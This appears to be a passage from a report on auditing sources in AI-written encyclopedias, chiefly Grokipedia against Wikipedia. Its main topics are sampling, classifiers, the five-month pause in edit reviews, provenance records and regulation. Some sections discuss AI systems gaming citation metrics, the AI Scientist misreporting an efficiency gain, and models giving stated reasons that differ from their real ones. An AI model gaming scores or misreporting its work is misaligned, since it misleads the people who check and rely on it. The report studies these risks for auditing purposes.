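The main classifier was almost always right when the two models agreed and, in cases with a clear answer, usually wrong when they disagreed. People checking more citations should therefore focus on those where the models disagree.

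When the models disagreed about a citation, the two people who also classified it agreed with each other only 30% of the time. One sided with Claude more often than with Gemini (54% against 22%), while the other sided with Gemini more often (48% against 38%). An auditor who had hired only one of them might have picked the wrong model as the better classifier. Many of these citations are ambiguous, such as an article from *City Journal*, a magazine published by a think tank. An auditor could write a clearer rule for such cases or report them as a separate group.

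By these figures, the two people would not agree on an answer for about a fifth of the 400 citations, and the main classifier is right on roughly 94% of the rest. Both rates may be different in the two full encyclopedias, because the sample, unlike real articles, had equal numbers of each type.

Where the two people agreed, the classifier identified all 20 government sources but only 18 of 22 user-written pages, so it may have undercounted user-written pages. But an error of that size on both sites couldn't explain why the share of user-written pages was nearly five times as high on Grokipedia.

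Agreement between models would be much weaker evidence if they were judging how reliable a source is. In Yang and Menczer's study, described earlier, models' ratings of news sites matched each other much more closely than they matched the experts' ratings. Two models are more likely to misjudge a newspaper's reliability in the same way than to make the same mistake about whether something is a newspaper.

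### How many citations should people check?

Some faults, such as a page that doesn't support a claim, take judgment to find. Suppose a share r of all citations has a certain fault, and people check n citations at random. The chance that they see at least one example is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.1% of citations, a random sample needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000, citations to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same number. The required sample size is practically the same for an encyclopedia with a million citations as for one with 60 million, but in the larger one a 0.1% fault rate means 60,000 bad citations.

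Grokipedia sometimes cites itself, which is a fault. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 such citations among the 257,486 Grokipedia citations in their sample, or 0.10%. Someone who checked 1,000 citations from the sample at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding no self-citations.

The self-citations were also clustered in 29 of the 1,000 articles. An auditor who read whole articles would have needed to read about 100, containing about 26,000 citations, for a 95% chance of finding a self-citation. Checking a few citations in many articles is usually better than checking every citation in a few.

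Measuring how common bad citations are takes many more checks than finding one. If 3,000 checks turn up three bad citations, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.3%. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, people would have to check nearly 100,000 citations.

### Checking the riskiest citations first

People can find rare bad citations much faster if a program first flags the risky ones. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million citations, of which 1,000 are bad. The program flags 20,000, perhaps because they lead to unrated sites or concern living people, and 800 of these, or 4%, are bad. To have a 95% chance of finding a bad citation, people need to check only about 74 of the flagged ones at random, instead of about 3,000 from the whole encyclopedia.

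The auditor then has to correct for having looked in the worst places. If people check 500 flagged citations and 500 others, they might find 20 bad ones in the flagged group and none in the other. That is 2% of everything they checked, but the flagged group makes up only 2% of the encyclopedia. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.08%

This is close to the true rate of 0.1%, but the 500 clean checks are also consistent with a rate of up to 0.6% among the unflagged citations, which would mean far more bad citations than the program flagged. Checking by risk is therefore useful for finding bad citations, but it provides only weak evidence that few remain.

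In comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, blacklisted sources were much more common in articles that Grok had rewritten, and more common still in rewritten articles on controversial topics, which suggests checking those articles first. An auditor could also sample citations in proportion to how often people read the articles. This would estimate how often readers encounter a bad source, but would mostly miss the obscure subjects where planted claims work best.

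### Wikimedia's model for missing citations

The Wikimedia Foundation runs a model that estimates how many sentences in a Wikipedia article lack a citation they need. In *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 100,000 sentences from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider their best, in five languages. They assumed that sentences with a citation needed one and that sentences without one didn't. The model's input is each sentence, along with the sentences before and after it, the section title and the language.

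The researchers tested the classifier on 30,000 sentences in ten languages. It correctly identified whether a sentence had a citation 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It found 74.3% of the sentences that had citations, but 34.5% of the sentences it flagged had none. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since editors often put one citation after several sentences, and German articles tend to list their sources at the end.

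Errors at this rate matter a lot for a single article's score, which is the number of uncited sentences that the model flags, divided by the sum of that number and the number of cited sentences. Suppose an article has 60 cited sentences and 40 that don't need a citation. Its score should be 0%, but the model would flag about 16 of the 40, so its score would be about 21%. Editors can use such scores to choose which articles to look at, but not to decide that a particular article is badly referenced.

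An older model classified only 59% of the English sentences correctly and identified 39.5% of those with citations. The ten-year history of Wikipedia's citations described earlier used a version of that model. The reported improvement may well be real, because the same model scored every year, but the estimate that more than 60% of sentences needing a citation have one is much less certain.

Four general language models from 2024, used without extra training, were right 52% to 57% of the time. Today's models may do much better, but speed also matters, because Wikipedia receives about six edits a second and Wikimedia wants an answer within half a second on ordinary processors. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues extend the task with a collection of examples in 18 languages.

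The model doesn't measure the reliability of cited sources, so an AI-written encyclopedia that cited a forum after every sentence would get a perfect score.

### Models that look for bad sources

D'Ignazi and colleagues' program looks for unreliable sources by predicting Wikipedia's verdicts from how editors treat each source. Across all the English topics they studied, it identified 82% of the unreliable sites, and 89% of the sites it flagged were unreliable. In history articles, it identified only 69% of the unreliable sites.

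The program would do worse on sites that nobody has discussed. About 60% of the sites in the test were unreliable, because editors mostly discuss sources that someone doubts. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 undiscussed sites are unreliable. At the same error rates, the program would catch 82 of those but flag about 135 of the 900 reliable sites, so more than six in ten of its warnings would be false.

The program rated ResearchGate as reliable because editors tend to leave links to it in place, although the list has it as unreliable. Those links often lead to free copies of peer-reviewed papers, so the editors who keep them may be right. This method doesn't work on the articles of an AI-written encyclopedia, which has no community of editors adding and removing links.

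A language model can grade any site without needing an editing history. On Ben Avraham and colleagues' scale, government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations get 7 or 8, and unverified blogs get at most 3. These scores don't depend on the claim being sourced, so the Kremlin's site could score higher than a careful local historian's blog even as a source on what happened at the front.

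The researchers compared three grading models, which ranked three research agents in the same order on nearly every measure. This shows that the graders are consistent, but they could still be wrong, and the main experiments didn't test the site grades against human judgments. In the earlier tests, other models rejected many reliable news sites, which is a reason for caution.

### Training a system to score well

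A measure that works for an audit can fail once developers train a system to do well on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in British monetary policy. The system learns whatever raises the score, which may not be the quality the score was meant to measure.

A score for citation support can miss false claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one plausible false one, and gave every claim a citation that matched it. They then gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. *DeepResearch Bench*'s citation score didn't change, even when every claim was false. Training a system only on that score would therefore not discourage false claims that have matching citations.

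The researchers' own factuality score fell as the false claims increased, because it is based on a search for evidence beyond the cited pages. But it excludes claims that can't be verified either way, so a report with 10 confirmed claims and 20 that nobody can check scores 100%. A system trained on this score could learn to replace claims that someone might contradict with claims that nobody can check.

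The other measures have similar weaknesses. A system could raise its average site score by citing leading journals for trivial facts, or improve its source profile by adding academic papers it hardly used. If developers rewarded it for citing sources with independent origins, it might learn to prefer copies reworded so heavily that the program no longer detected them as copies.

None of these studies trained an AI author on its measure, so we don't know how quickly this would happen. But people also improve most on what others measure. Baigutanova and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors removed the worst sources on their own list but not those on an outside list. An auditor who checked only the editors' list would have overestimated how much Wikipedia's sources had improved.

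Developers can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training. People could examine a new random sample of citations each time and judge both whether each source supports its claim and whether it was a good choice for that claim. Suppose training raises the citation support score from 80% to 95%, but the share of citations people consider good choices stays at 70%. The system has then become better at matching pages to sentences but no better at choosing pages.

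## Who can find and correct bad source choices?

Readers of Grokipedia can report a bad source, but only xAI's systems can replace it. Those systems stopped reviewing suggestions around 24 April 2026 and didn't start again until late September. xAI didn't announce the pause. DiResta and Robertson, who work at Georgetown and Stanford, worked it out from outside the company and published their findings in August.

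### Five months without corrections

The researchers first noticed that some suggested changes to Grokipedia had been waiting more than six weeks for a decision. In the months after the site's launch, the median suggestion got one in about three minutes. They wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested adding a simple fact to the article on SpaceX, which didn't mention that the company had begun selling shares to the public in June. They got no decision, and neither had readers who had suggested the same change as early as the day after the sale.

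The researchers then looked at popular articles. Grokipedia doesn't publish a ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing any word a user types. The researchers entered the 10,000 most common title words and collected more than 300,000 articles. Of these, 34,519 had suggested edits, with 225,496 edits in total. Grok had not accepted or rejected any of them in the previous three months. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found that none of the text had changed.

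About 97% of the suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of those before April, so a flood of spam can't explain the pause. Grok's own suggestions, which made up more than half of the total, had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April. That looks more like a deliberate shutdown than a technical failure, but the researchers couldn't find out why it happened.

In August, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. People had submitted roughly 3,000 since April, or about 216 a week. If both figures are right, most of the backlog is older than the pause, so the three-minute median left out many suggestions that Grok had never dealt with.

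The public record of decisions was also wrong. Each suggestion is attached to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have broken many of those links. Accepted suggestions then appeared in the log as "rejected". For example, Grok had approved ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. The researchers could tell only because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved the earlier decisions.

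IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese news report from 1 October, describes a new version of Grokipedia that accepts edits again and has a redesigned page for following them. Grokipedia resumed reviewing edits about seven weeks after DiResta and Robertson's article, but there is no evidence that the article was the reason.

### How Wikipedia's editors correct an error

If a Wikipedia article cites a forum post for the opening date of the Marrick Point lighthouse, a reader can usually replace it with a better source in a minute. The old version stays in the article's public history. Editors who follow the article see the change and can undo it, and they argue over disagreements on its discussion page. Switching off one program could not halt this process for five months.

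Bad source choices get corrected only if somebody looks for them. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that many of the most popular articles are very informative, but the next tier doesn't get consistent attention. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that more than half of its articles never improve in quality. Experienced editors also spend much of their time on administration and on checking other people's work.

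The person who knows most about an error may be reluctant to fix it. Adair thinks Wikipedia's article about him emphasises the wrong events, but he hasn't changed it because of the site's rules on conflicts of interest. He could suggest changes on the discussion page, but a volunteer would have to find time to read them.

The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* lists "zero risk of burnout" among the advantages of an encyclopedia written by AI. This is an advantage over volunteers, but the pause shows that an AI encyclopedia can still stop being maintained.

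### Does AI drive Wikipedia's editors away?

If AI products draw people away from Wikipedia, fewer volunteers will be left to find bad sources there. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers on the same subject with articles that didn't. Among new, popular articles, editing and readership fell more for the similar ones after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. This suggests that some people stopped using Wikipedia where a chatbot could tell them the same thing.

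Grokipedia's launch seems to have had the opposite effect. Leung and Strumpf, two economists, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, some with a matching Grokipedia article and some without. According to a summary by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, the biographies with a match later received more page views and more human editing. The increase in editing was larger where the Grokipedia version differed more from Wikipedia's. Bayer (2026), who reviewed the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, calls the conclusion surprising.

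One explanation is that editors read the rival version and found things to add or defend. But *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles that people had recently been editing. Some of the extra editing where the two versions differed might therefore have happened anyway, for example because the article's subject was in the news.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to Wikipedia, while a rival encyclopedia gives editors something to compare their work with. Leung and Strumpf measured only the short-run effect, which may fade. More editing doesn't necessarily mean better sources, and nobody seems to have checked whether the extra edits improved the citations.

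### A record for each claim

A Wikipedia article's edit history shows who changed a sentence and when, but often not why they chose one source over another. An AI system could record why it chose its sources for every sentence. To check those choices, an outsider needs to see the passage the system relied on, the sources it rejected and why, and any later changes.

W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, already covers part of this. It describes how something came to exist in terms of entities, activities and agents. For an encyclopedia, the entities would be web pages and versions of articles, the activities would be searches and rewrites, and the agents would be the people or programs responsible. A PROV record could show that Grok used a history of lighthouses when it wrote the fourth version of an article. In its usual form, the record wouldn't show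 which sentences came from the book or whether the book supported them.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose adding that missing layer to research agents. Their record links sources, reasoning steps and claims. For each source, it stores the address, an excerpt and the time the agent retrieved it. For each reasoning step, it stores what the model inferred, the type of inference and which model made it. For each claim, it stores the wording and its place in the report. Each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a strength from 0 to 1.

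The table shows a made-up record for one sentence about the lighthouse. It includes the reasons for rejecting sources and the history of changes, which Rasheed and colleagues did not propose.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The Marrick Point lighthouse entered service in 1876." (History section, second sentence) |
| Passage relied on | Harbour board's logbook, 1876: "Lamp lit tonight for the first time." Retrieved 9 May 2026; supports the claim, strength 0.97 |
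| Reasoning step | A lighthouse enters service when its keepers first light the lamp (deduction, with the model's name and version) |
| Source that contradicts the claim | University press history, page 112, gives 1874. Rejected because the author took the year from the foundation stone |
| Other source rejected | Travel forum post gives 1874. Rejected because the writer is anonymous and doesn't say how they knew |
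| Earlier version | Until 9 May 2026 the article gave 1874 and cited the university press history |

A reader can check this sentence by opening one page of the logbook. If the historian used foundation stones as a source for every lighthouse in the book, an auditor could also search the records for all the sentences that rely on them and correct those sentences together.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest four measures for judging such records:

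- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between the sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In the paper's example, an agent uses four sources to answer a question and makes three claims. An ordinary agent scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while one that keeps full records scores 1 on all three. The example only illustrates the measures, and the paper doesn't test whether keeping full records would improve real agents' scores.

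The measure of contradictions counts conflicts only among sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that found the university press history and stopped searching would have none to report. The record should therefore include the agent's searches and the results it chose not to open.

### What would the records cost?

At two kilobytes each, records for 60 million citations would need about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Creating the records would take more work than storing them, because the system has to extract passages, compare them with claims and write down its reasons. Rasheed and colleagues argue that this is less work than repairing errors later, and that programs could check the finished records in milliseconds per claim. Both arguments are plausible, but Rasheed and colleagues give no measurements from a working system of this kind.

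Checking can take a lot of work without records. For example, the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, reported that it had made neural network training more efficient, but its method had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. Independent evaluators had to read its code and logs for hours to find out what had gone wrong.

For an encyclopedia, recording the passage that supports each claim would mostly save people's time. Suppose it takes five minutes to find the relevant passage in a cited source and compare it with the claim, but only one minute if the record already contains the passage. Checking a random sample of 3,000 citations would take 50 hours instead of 250. The checkers should still open some of the original sources, because a system could copy a passage wrongly or leave out the sentence that qualifies it.

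### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The model also writes the reasons in the record, and they may not be the ones it acted on. It might reject the university press history because it prefers official records to books, then give the foundation stone as its reason because that makes a better explanation. Rasheed and colleagues complain that ordinary logs don't show why an agent reached a conclusion, but their reasoning steps would have the same problem if the model wrote them afterwards.

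There is some reason to worry about this, since the models in Schuster and colleagues' tests didn't always favour the sources they had called more credible. But the models were making general statements about sources, not explaining particular choices.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the thing it mentions. For the lighthouse, they could remove the reference to the foundation stone from the book's text and run the task again 20 times. If the model still rejected the book just as often, the reference probably wasn't needed for its decision. They could then restore the reference and change the publisher's name to see whether that mattered. The test isn't conclusive, because two reasons can each be enough on their own. It also requires the same model, instructions and search results that the encyclopedia used, so outsiders can run it only if the developer lets them.

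If an AI system gives a false reason for choosing a source, the sentence it wrote may still be true. Anyone can check that the date in the logbook is 1876. The real reason matters more for predicting the system's other choices, since a hidden preference for official records would affect thousands of other articles.

### Who could check an AI author today?

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
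|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, searches and all versions, if it keeps them | Change one article or all of them |
| Volunteer editors | On Wikipedia, sources, edits and public discussions; on Grokipedia, articles and the log of suggestions | Change Wikipedia; make suggestions to Grokipedia |
| Outside researchers | Public pages and any copies that someone saved | Publish what they find |
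| Rating bodies | Mostly the same public pages | Publish ratings that others may use |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Enforce legal duties, few of which concern sources |

Only the developer could correct a pattern of bad source choices across the whole encyclopedia, but it is also judging its own work. Grokipedia labels its articles "fact-checked by Grok", including the one in which Adair found 32 errors. Developers could make their decisions easier to trust by keeping a log in which later changes can be detected. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later code, and anyone who had saved a recent code could detect the change. Such a log would have exposed the altered decisions on Grokipedia without the Tow Center's copy, though it wouldn't show whether a decision was right.

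Volunteers have put a lot of work into Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of the human suggestions, nearly 40,000 in all. One had submitted more than 8,000 corrections. When reviewing stopped, even these contributors could only complain. One said that someone at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when the company would fix it. xAI could let a panel of such contributors settle disputes about sources and require Grok to follow its decisions.

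Wikipedia's volunteers do have that power, and they can also use it to exclude people. In 2026 they banned Larry Sanger, who had been recruiting followers to help change the site's rules on representing viewpoints. Gustafson says Sanger's proposal was allowed but his methods broke the rules for fair discussion. Critics of Wikipedia may not accept this explanation, but they can read the discussions and judge for themselves.

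Outside researchers have found most of the known problems with Grokipedia's sources. *What did Elon change?* was based on a copy of almost the whole site, but outsiders can lose this kind of access. Grokipedia's public feed of edits stopped working between mid-January and early March 2026, before the reviewing stopped. Public data can also be misleading. Grokipedia's counter showed more than 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama in about nine months, or about nine million a month, while the analytics firm Similarweb estimated only 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June. The counter may include automated traffic, and an auditor would need to know whether it does in order to check the most-read articles first.

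Rating bodies such as NewsGuard could test how well an AI encyclopedia corrects errors, in addition to giving it an overall grade. Each month they could submit a set of well-documented corrections, then publish how many the site accepted and how long it took. This test would have revealed Grokipedia's pause within weeks. Nobody has to act on a rating, though, so it works only if search companies, schools or AI developers pay attention to it.

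Regulators have the strongest powers, but current law barely covers how an encyclopedia chooses its sources. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks such as harm to public debate, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Wikipedia has had these duties since 2023. Grokipedia, which is less open, almost certainly falls below the threshold if Similarweb's estimate of its worldwide traffic is roughly right. It may not count as a platform at all, because the company's model, rather than users, writes the articles.

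The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers can learn from this disclosure that AI wrote an article, but not why the article cites a particular source, such as a forum.

European data protection law comes closest to giving people a right to have an encyclopedia corrected. People in the EU can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them, and it normally has to respond within a month, or three months in difficult cases. Someone who made a formal request about a Grokipedia biography in late April 2026 should have had an answer by late July, two months before reviewing resumed. The law has exceptions for journalism and academic work, and it isn't clear whether an AI encyclopedia qualifies. The right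 also covers only living people's data, so people can't use it to correct errors about other subjects, such as the date of a lighthouse.
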